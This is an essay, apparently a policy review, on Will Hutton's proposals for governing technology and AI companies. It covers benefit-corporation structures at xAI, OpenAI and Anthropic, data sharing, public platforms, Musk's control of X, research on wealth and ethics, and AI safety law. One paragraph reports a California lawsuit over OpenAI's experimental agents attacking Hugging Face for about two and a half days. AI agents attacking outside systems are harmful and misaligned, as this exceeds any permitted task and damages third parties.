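Elon Musk's xAI incorporated in Nevada as a benefit corporation. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of the company's effect on society and the environment. xAI gave up this status in May 2024 without announcing it, and a year later Fortune (2025) still listed it as a benefit corporation. A voluntary duty depends heavily on publicity, and hardly anyone noticed that xAI had dropped this one. The company merged with Musk's rocket maker, SpaceX, in early 2026, and *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) reports that it took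 that name in July. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap* (Parekh, 2026) puts Musk's share of SpaceX's votes at 84%.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a company that capped its investors' profits. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, recounts that in December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn that company into a Delaware public benefit corporation and free it from the nonprofit's control. Former employees and charities asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose. In May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in charge.

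The two states let the revised plan go ahead in October 2025. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he had won concessions on safety and on the use of charitable assets. On safety and security questions, the terms require the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. That comes close to Hutton's "overriding purpose", though only on that subject. But the attorneys general could bargain for these terms because OpenAI had started as a charity, and they would not have had that opening with a company founded as a public benefit corporation.

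*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics of the deal, reviews its first year. Nine of the eleven directors of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, also sit on the board of the company they are meant to supervise. The deal required one more director without a seat on the company's board within a year, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano filled that position about six weeks before the deadline. The critics also object to a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras, in which three OpenAI directors and executives own shares. OpenAI has followed the rule on board seats, but the people who should put the mission first still have strong reasons to care about the company's valuation.

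Outside pressure has relied on other laws. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports an investigation into user safety, data practices and child protection. California has since sued OpenAI over an incident in July 2026, when the company's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed such models without adequate safeguards. The complaint names both the foundation and the public benefit corporation as defendants, but it relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law, which would apply equally to a company with no public purpose.

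Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. This gives the trustees more power than Hutton explicitly proposes for his independent directors. But the company chose the arrangement itself, and no public body appoints the trustees.

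Anthropic's seven co-founders also share control of a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Holders of ordinary shares divide the remaining 49.9%, however many shares they buy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The structure therefore protects the mission from outside investors, who bought $81.3 billion of shares in November (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), but offers less protection if the founders change their minds.

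Suppliers and staff may constrain independent directors more than shareholders do. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, describes how OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but Microsoft, which supplied money and computing, and a workforce that OpenAI could not replace got him reinstated. Hutton's independent directors would face the same problem at any company that depends on a few suppliers and a few hundred specialists.

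Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, an ordinary for-profit company that also promises to benefit humanity, and concludes that all three resolve tensions "in favor of financial interest". Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls the public benefit corporation "ethics-washing". The form may have influenced OpenAI and Anthropic in ways outsiders can't see, since it is hard to know how they would have behaved as ordinary companies. Still, the clearest constraint on any of these companies came from charity law, and xAI was able to drop its public-benefit duties unnoticed.

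This record favours the compulsory parts of Hutton's plan. ImpactAlpha's *Musk plays savior, Andreessen goes Marxist* likewise proposes that every AI company become a benefit corporation, possibly with a trust that must vote in the public interest. Hutton's yearly public report would fill another gap. Securities law makes companies disclose risks to investors, but Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote little about risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus to cover them.

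### The Data Charter

Andersen and Hutton start from the principle that people own their personal data. Their proposed Data Charter would presume that everyone agrees to share it under "fair use principles". Organisations would have to let people opt out, show them how their data was used and give them a way to seek redress. The law would focus less on protecting data from use and more on governing how organisations use it.

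The case for sharing by default is strongest in fields like medical research. Suppose a health service has a million patients and only 5% ever change a setting. Researchers would get 950,000 records if sharing is the default, but only 50,000 if patients have to opt in. Those 50,000 patients would probably differ from the rest, and researchers could easily miss a rare side effect.

The privacy objection is that most of those 950,000 people have not decided anything, and their inertia benefits a company that wants to sell advertising as much as it benefits a cancer researcher. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation had taken effect a month before Andersen and Hutton published their foreword. It requires a clear positive act for consent, although organisations can use data without consent on some other grounds, including certain public tasks. The charter would make sharing the default,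 whereas European law requires organisations to justify it.

Using people's data until they object also fits awkwardly with the idea that they own it. Car owners expect to be asked before someone borrows their car. Hutton wrote in The Guardian two months later that "if citizens are to allow their data to be aggregated", they must have "cast-iron guarantees" about its use, which suggests they would be asked first. The two positions are compatible if the guarantee covers only what happens after collection, but then it has to be very strong, because no redress procedure can recall a file that others have copied.

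The Cambridge Analytica scandal shows how an opt-out can fail. In *Big Tech*, the writer and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow explains that the firm obtained information about the Facebook friends of people who used certain apps. Those friends may never have heard of the apps, so they had no reason to look for a way to opt out. Doctorow wants people to be able to block collection they have not agreed to, and researchers to be free to test whether Facebook keeps its promises.

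Andersen and Hutton rely on the companies themselves for much of this checking. They propose that each company create an ethics board to report regularly on its use of data, but they don't say who would appoint the members or whether the board could stop a project. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later after protests about its membership, which suggests that such a body has little security when the company can abolish it. Hutton's own plan for utilities is a better model because the government appoints the independent directors and they report to somebody outside the company.

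The charter is also supposed to weaken monopoly, but whether it would do so depends on who receives the data, which Andersen and Hutton do not settle. If a search engine shares its users' queries with smaller competitors, those competitors can improve their results. If "sharing" mostly means that users hand their queries to the search engine, the default feeds the data loop that helped to make it dominant.

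### Public platforms and nationalisation

Hutton accuses the "hard left" of "expensively nationalising assets that don't need nationalising". His practical objections in the utilities column are that buying the companies would add to public debt, the Treasury would limit their borrowing, and ministers would interfere in running them. But he accepts public ownership as a penalty of last resort. In the foreword, he and Andersen see a possible case for "public benefit digital platforms" where a private monopoly looks unassailable. These would compete with the private company without changing its ownership.

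Schneier on Security's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* makes a similar proposal for publicly funded AI models, which would set a standard of price, quality and ethics for private companies to beat. A public chatbot could be useful from its first day because, unlike a social network, it doesn't need other users. But leading models are expensive to develop. Britain's Sovereign AI Fund started with £500 million, and Anthropic raised more than a hundred times as much in its share sale. A public service could save money by running models that others have released, but it would then depend on those developers.

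Nick Srnicek, a political economist who studies platforms, argued in 2019 that competition drives much of the harm. Companies collect more data and work harder to hold people's attention because they fear losing both to a rival. On this view, four competing social networks might be worse than one, and the answer is to run platforms as public services. An older argument is that platforms resemble railways and other natural monopolies. The Adam Smith Institute's *It's as if the last 38 years haven't happened, isn't it?* replies that a monopoly that newcomers can still challenge will not exploit its customers as a natural monopoly would.

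Srnicek's point is a serious problem for Hutton, who wants both more competition and less data harvesting. Hutton's texts contain a partial reply, which is that if every competitor has the same duties, none gains by breaking them. This works for data misuse, which a regulator can define and punish, but less well for attention, because a company can make its app more absorbing without breaking any rule on data. Public ownership would remove the profit motive but also give the government control of people's messages and search histories. Hutton mentions China's use of the same technologies for surveillance, though he does not use it as an argument against public platforms.

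Ownership has become a more urgent question in Britain. Dillow, in *On the productive state*, argues that better regulation cannot fix failing privatised industries, and quotes the economist George Stigler's view that industries acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Hutton also thinks regulators come to see things as the industry does, which is why he wants independent directors. But directors work even closer to the company than regulators do, so they may be no harder to win over.

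Darling reports in *Who owns the future?* that more than a third of the companies in the Sovereign AI Fund are American-owned and that ministers attached no conditions to the money, so they cannot stop a company from moving abroad or selling itself to a technology giant. Hutton's foundation share would suit this case well, because a government can set terms when it invests without buying the whole company. American politicians are discussing larger stakes, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed public ownership of up to 50% of leading AI companies.

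### Whether costly duties protect the giants

Doctorow thinks rules meant to restrain technology companies can make their dominance permanent. His example is the EU's plan, then under debate, to make platforms filter uploads for copyright infringement. Google and Facebook could afford the hundreds of millions of dollars this would take, but a young competitor could not. He compares the result to a constitutional monarchy, in which officials place modest limits on rulers whose right to rule nobody questions.

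If ethics boards, audits and complaints procedures cost £10 million a year, a platform with a billion users pays 1p per user, while one with a million users pays £10 per user. Hutton's wording worsens this disadvantage for smaller platforms because he applies the duty to "every company entrusted with the collection and dissemination of data", without exemption. The EU's later Digital Services Act avoids part of this problem by reserving the heaviest duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

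Hutton can fairly answer that he does not accept the big companies' dominance. He wants authorities to block takeovers and let small firms form alliances, alongside the public-interest duties. The legal clause itself would cost a start-up little. But he proposes nothing like Doctorow's main remedy, which is to let people leave Facebook and still exchange messages with friends who stay. This would weaken Facebook's hold on its users without breaking up the network they value, and would immediately help a small rival.

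## Elon Musk, social media and AI companies that set their own rules

Hutton's plan for company constitutions depends on owners and directors who follow the rules. In November 2023 he wrote an Observer column, which the Taipei Times reprinted, about very rich men who he thinks don't follow them. That week Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and interviewed Elon Musk on stage. On the day of the interview, a New York jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, of fraud.

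Hutton begins the column by arguing that people now treat a technology fortune as a sign of insight into the future, so politicians and investors have stopped being sceptical. He credits Musk with Tesla's electric cars and SpaceX's reusable rockets. But he also mentions that Musk lost $25 billion on Twitter, now X, and that the American financial regulator barred him from chairing Tesla for three years.

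Hutton adds that great wealth makes people believe that different rules apply to them. Rich followers of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, can then justify this belief on the grounds that they intend to spend their fortunes on humanity. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, persuaded Bankman-Fried, then a student, to seek a high income and give some of it away. Bankman-Fried later stole at least $10 billion.

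Sam Bankman-Fried's 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen shows how such reasoning can go wrong. He accepted in principle a repeated bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, since 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the expected value is 22% higher, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Someone who counts only expected good could use the same logic to justify gambling with customers' deposits. Effective altruism doesn't require this, and MacAskill condemned the fraud.

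Neither Bankman-Fried nor Musk fits Hutton's argument well. Hutton writes that Bankman-Fried "created no real wealth" and stole what he had, so his riches came from breaking the rules and can hardly explain why he first broke them. Musk once called MacAskill's philosophy a close match for his own, but that is weak evidence that he is a follower.

Under the Bletchley agreement, AI companies would voluntarily open their models to governments for safety checks. Hutton calls this "only a baby step". Musk had already taken X out of the EU's voluntary code on disinformation that May. Hutton therefore wants compulsory rules, and wants AI companies to guarantee that the technology works "unambiguously for our benefit". He wants more support for the International Panel on the Information Environment, which the Oxford academic Philip Howard launched on the model of the UN's climate panel. He also prefers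 taxes on wealth to philanthropy, partly because public agencies such as NASA helped create technology fortunes.

The panel could assess evidence but could not give a company orders. Hutton names no tax rate. A tax of 2% a year on a $200 billion fortune that earns 7%, for example, would raise $4 billion in the first year, but the fortune would still double in about 15 years instead of 10, and its owner would still control the same platform.

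### Do richer people break more rules?

Hutton cites the Berkeley psychologist Dacher Keltner for his claim about the rich. The main source is a 2012 paper by Piff, Stancato, Keltner and colleagues. *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* reports seven studies. The last column below gives the size of each main effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the estimate. By convention, a result is statistically significant if this ratio is about 2 or more.

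| Study | What the researchers measured | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drivers cutting in at a junction | 2.00 |
| 2 | Drivers failing to stop for a pedestrian | 2.05 |
| 3 | Answers to eight ethical scenarios | 2.05 |
| 4 | Sweets taken from a jar meant for children | 3.18 |
| 5 | Willingness to mislead a job candidate | 2.39 |
| 6 | Exaggerating a dice score to win a prize | 1.98 |
| 7 | Willingness to steal or take bribes at work | 2.00 |

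In the first study, observers rated 274 cars from 1 to 5 by make, age and appearance, and noted which drivers cut in. Each step up the scale multiplied the odds of cutting in by about 1.4, but the margin of error ranges from almost no effect to a doubling. A car is also an unreliable sign of its driver's wealth, and the same observers judged both the car and the driving.

The fourth study is better evidence of cause, because the researchers altered how people saw their own rank. Participants led to feel superior by comparing themselves with people at the bottom of society took 1.17 sweets on average, against 0.60 for those who compared themselves with people at the top. But feeling superior for a few minutes is very different from having Musk's wealth and power. In the seventh study, poorer participants who had just listed the benefits of greed were as willing to behave badly as richer ones.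 Piff and colleagues concluded that the classes differ in their usual tendencies, and not necessarily in their capacity for unethical behaviour.

Five of the seven ratios lie between 1.98 and 2.05, suspiciously close to the threshold for significance. If the true effects were as large as the average result suggests, each study would have had about a 60% chance of reaching significance, and all seven would do so only about 3% of the time (0.6⁷ ≈ 0.03). The psychologist Gregory Francis made a similar calculation in 2012 and suspected publication bias. Piff and his co-authors replied that this method is unreliable with so few studies.

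Gelman (2016) made a related complaint on his statistics blog, in *The problems are everywhere, once you know to look*. The paper he criticises reports a *p*-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect) below 0.05 in its first two studies and below 0.04 in the third, as if the third were stronger evidence. This may be only a bad habit, or it may point to unreported studies or to "forking paths", the many ways a researcher can choose to analyse data after seeing them.

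Larger studies have mostly failed to support the claim. *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* repeated the job-candidate task and found no evidence that people of higher class were more deceptive, and in most samples they were less so. They also did not cheat more when they, rather than someone else, stood to gain. *Experimental evidence of the effect of financial incentives and detection on dishonesty* cites a Dutch field experiment by James Andreoni and colleagues, who delivered misaddressed envelopes containing money to rich and poor homes. They found no difference in ethics between rich and poor after accounting for the pressures of poverty.

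*A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* used surveys of thousands of people and found that those of higher class mostly gave and volunteered more. This is weaker evidence against Hutton, because a person can give generously and still break rules, as he accuses Bankman-Fried of doing.

None of these studies tested billionaires. Hutton might do better to rely on research into power, since Musk runs companies as well as owning them. The review *On power and its corrupting effects* links power to entitlement and reports that powerful people often don't notice when they treat others unfairly. It also reports that power strengthens self-interest in people who already have selfish goals, so its effect depends on the person.

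### The case for regulation without the psychology

Wealth can encourage rule-breaking more simply, by making the penalty affordable. Piff and colleagues themselves suggest that the rich may behave worse because they can pay for the consequences. A $1 million fine would ruin most people, but it is 0.0005% of a $200 billion fortune. This explanation doesn't depend on wealth changing anyone's character, and it leads directly to Hutton's demand for tougher penalties.

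A modest and scrupulous chief executive may also take risks with other people's safety. Suppose another month of tests would cost an AI company £50 million and remove a 1% chance of an accident that would do £20 billion of damage. The tests would save society £200 million on average. But if the company could never pay more than £2 billion in compensation, they would save the company only £20 million on average, so it would lose money by running them. A law requiring the tests would correct this whether the company's owner is a billionaire or a pension fund.

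Hutton makes this better argument himself in *AI is a force for good* (The Guardian, 2025), where he writes that American AI companies "don't have to care" about safety in their race for commercial advantage. His case for regulation would be nearly as strong without the claim about rich people's morals.

### How X gave Musk political influence

X is a difficult case for Hutton's theory that companies turn scale into political power. According to Magalhães (2024), in *Musk Reinvented Platform Power. We Should Take Heed*, many users left and advertisers withdrew after Musk bought it, yet his political influence grew. Social media companies had previously built large moderation departments to keep users and advertisers happy, and had a commercial reason to avoid open partisanship. Musk took the company private, cut its safety staff and tried to replace advertising with subscriptions, which freed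 him from much of this commercial pressure. He then had X's software push his posts to all users and welcomed back far-right accounts.

Magalhães thinks Musk gained political capital worth more than the $44 billion he paid for Twitter, because politicians saw an ally with a platform and the will to use it. X wasn't the only source of that capital, since Musk also spent more than $250 million on the 2024 American election. His public falling-out with President Trump in June 2025 suggests that such influence is insecure. But the episode shows that a shrinking, loss-making network can still be politically useful to an owner who can afford the losses. Competition law would have offered little protection, since Musk owned no other social network when he bought Twitter.

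A few months earlier, Hutton (2024) had argued in *Murdoch's dynastic power play is a warning* that vast fortunes buy political influence both directly and through media ownership. He cites Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg as examples, but writes mainly about Rupert Murdoch, who was asking a Nevada court to let him change a family trust so that his son Lachlan would control his newspapers and television channels. The court refused, but Lachlan gained control in a 2025 family settlement in which his siblings accepted payment for their shares.

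### What Hutton has proposed since 2023

In July 2024 Hutton wrote again about the morals of the wealthy, in a column that appears as Rawabet Center's *The rich were led to believe they were different*. He argues that fortunes depend largely on universities, finance and large markets, and partly on luck, so the rich should pay their taxes and accept a duty to serve the country. He criticises British opponents of VAT on private school fees and of higher taxes on wealthy residents with foreign domicile. He is more favourable to technology companies than he was eight months earlier, writing that a commitment to a "great purpose" typically drives the fastest-growing ones.

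The Adam Smith Institute's *If people don't grasp the basics then* replies that entrepreneurs become wealthy by benefiting society. It cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value they created. This is a fair objection to the view that wealth benefits others only when the state taxes it. But the estimate is an average for the whole economy and may not apply to a company with a monopoly. It also doesn't show how much tax a rich person should pay.

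The *AI is a force for good* column followed on 26 January 2025, six days after Trump cancelled President Biden's order on AI safety. That order had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. Hutton predicts a "torrent of disinformation" from American technology companies and no check on biased software in courts and hiring. He overstates the change, because the order had never let the government block a model, and discrimination law still applied.

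Hutton argues that Britain should respond by building its own AI industry, with well-designed regulation to keep the public's trust. He backs the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and its proposed Sovereign AI unit, and regrets that Britain let SoftBank buy the chip designer Arm and Google buy the AI laboratory DeepMind. He calls for "no AI without representation" and wants Britain to find allies in the EU and resist American dominance.

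In 2018 Hutton called Britain "defenceless" and looked to the EU to restrain the big technology companies. By 2025 he was asking the British state to create national champions, though he still wanted European partners. Restraining companies and promoting them can conflict, because a government that has promoted a champion may be reluctant to regulate it. The Sovereign AI Fund also started with far less money than the American Stargate project that alarmed him, which planned to spend hundreds of times as much, $500 billion over four years.

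That column mentions Musk only in passing, and none of the headlines from May 2024 to January 2025 on The Observer's *Will Hutton* page mentions him or X. Jennings (2025) attacks Musk more directly in the same paper. *Musk won't stop* urges the government and politicians to leave X after Musk called on the English to ally with "hard men" such as the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. Leaving requires no new law and no judgement about which posts are true. But a minister who is the only one to leave loses an audience and barely weakens the platform, so politicians would have to leave together.

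### A duty to publish true content

In his 2018 Guardian column, Hutton proposed to fight disinformation by having everyone who spreads public information on any platform commit to providing "content that is true". He thought a collective promise by the media could counter politicians who dismiss accurate reports as fake news. A newspaper company could write the promise into its articles of association, but an individual with a million followers has no such document, so a separate law would be needed to extend the duty to many of the people who spread false stories.

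The hardest question is who would decide what is true. Hutton's own example shows the difficulty. He says The Washington Post had counted more than 3,000 lies by Trump, but the paper was counting "false or misleading claims". A misleading claim may be literally accurate, and a false one is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. The duty would change little if publishers judged themselves, but if a government agency judged them, a president who calls accurate reporting fake would control it.

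In *Musk Right to Defend Free Speech*, Lesh objects to the whole approach. He wrote it after the English riots of summer 2024, when false claims about a murderer's identity had spread on X. He argues that blaming the riots on disinformation treats people as "empty vessels" whom others can manipulate. People are certainly responsible for their own violence, so removing the false reports might not have prevented the riots, but the reports could still have contributed to them.

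Checking on a large scale would introduce its own errors. If a platform had 100 million posts a day and 1% were false, software that judged 95% of posts correctly would catch 950,000 false posts but also flag 4.95 million true ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be true. It would be more workable to require publishers to take reasonable care, show their sources and correct mistakes promptly.

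British and European law avoids a general duty of truth and mostly regulates how platforms manage risk.

| | Hutton's duty | UK Online Safety Act | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply? | Anyone spreading public information | Search engines and services that carry users' posts | Online services, with extra duties for the largest |
| False but legal posts | Breach the duty | Adults may generally see them | The largest platforms must reduce serious risks, for example to elections |
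| Who enforces it? | Not specified | Ofcom, the communications regulator | The European Commission and national regulators |
| Maximum fine | Not specified | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | 6% of worldwide turnover |

The British Act does punish some lies. It bans sending, without a reasonable excuse, a message that the sender knows is false and intends to cause serious enough psychological or physical harm to its likely audience. Prosecutors must prove knowledge and intent, so someone who repeats a rumour in good faith commits no offence. The Act also exempts recognised news publishers, the group whose commitment to truth Hutton most wanted.

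In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. It found that X's paid blue ticks misled users about whose identity X had verified, that its public record of advertisements was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers who wanted data. The Commission did not have to judge whether any post was true to reach these findings. In January 2026 both Ofcom and the Commission opened investigations into X over xAI's chatbot Grok, which had produced sexualised images of real people. Those cases concern illegal content and risk assessment, for which regulators have firmer standards than they would have for judging truth.

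The EU has also given more legal weight to the disinformation code that X left. Since July 2025, regulators have used it as a benchmark for judging whether a large platform has reduced its risks. Companies can still refuse to sign, but they must then show that they meet their legal duties by other means.

### From the Bletchley promises to law

AI companies have also set their own safety rules. At a second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks and to stop developing a model if they could not keep its risks within limits they had set. These promises were voluntary, like those made at Bletchley.

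Parts of them are now law. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. A California law in force since January 2026 makes the largest developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. Each company still chooses its own safety limits, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a company worth hundreds of billions.

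Government testing before release, the central promise at Bletchley, remains largely voluntary. The European Commission can demand access to a model to check whether it complies with the law, but developers do not need a government's approval to release one. Britain's AI Security Institute, which Sunak's government founded around the time of the summit, tests new models with the companies' agreement. Biden's order had gone further, but Trump could cancel it because Congress had never made it law. In January 2025, Hutton hoped that Britain would take a different course from Washington. Two weeks later, at the Paris summit, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration on AI.
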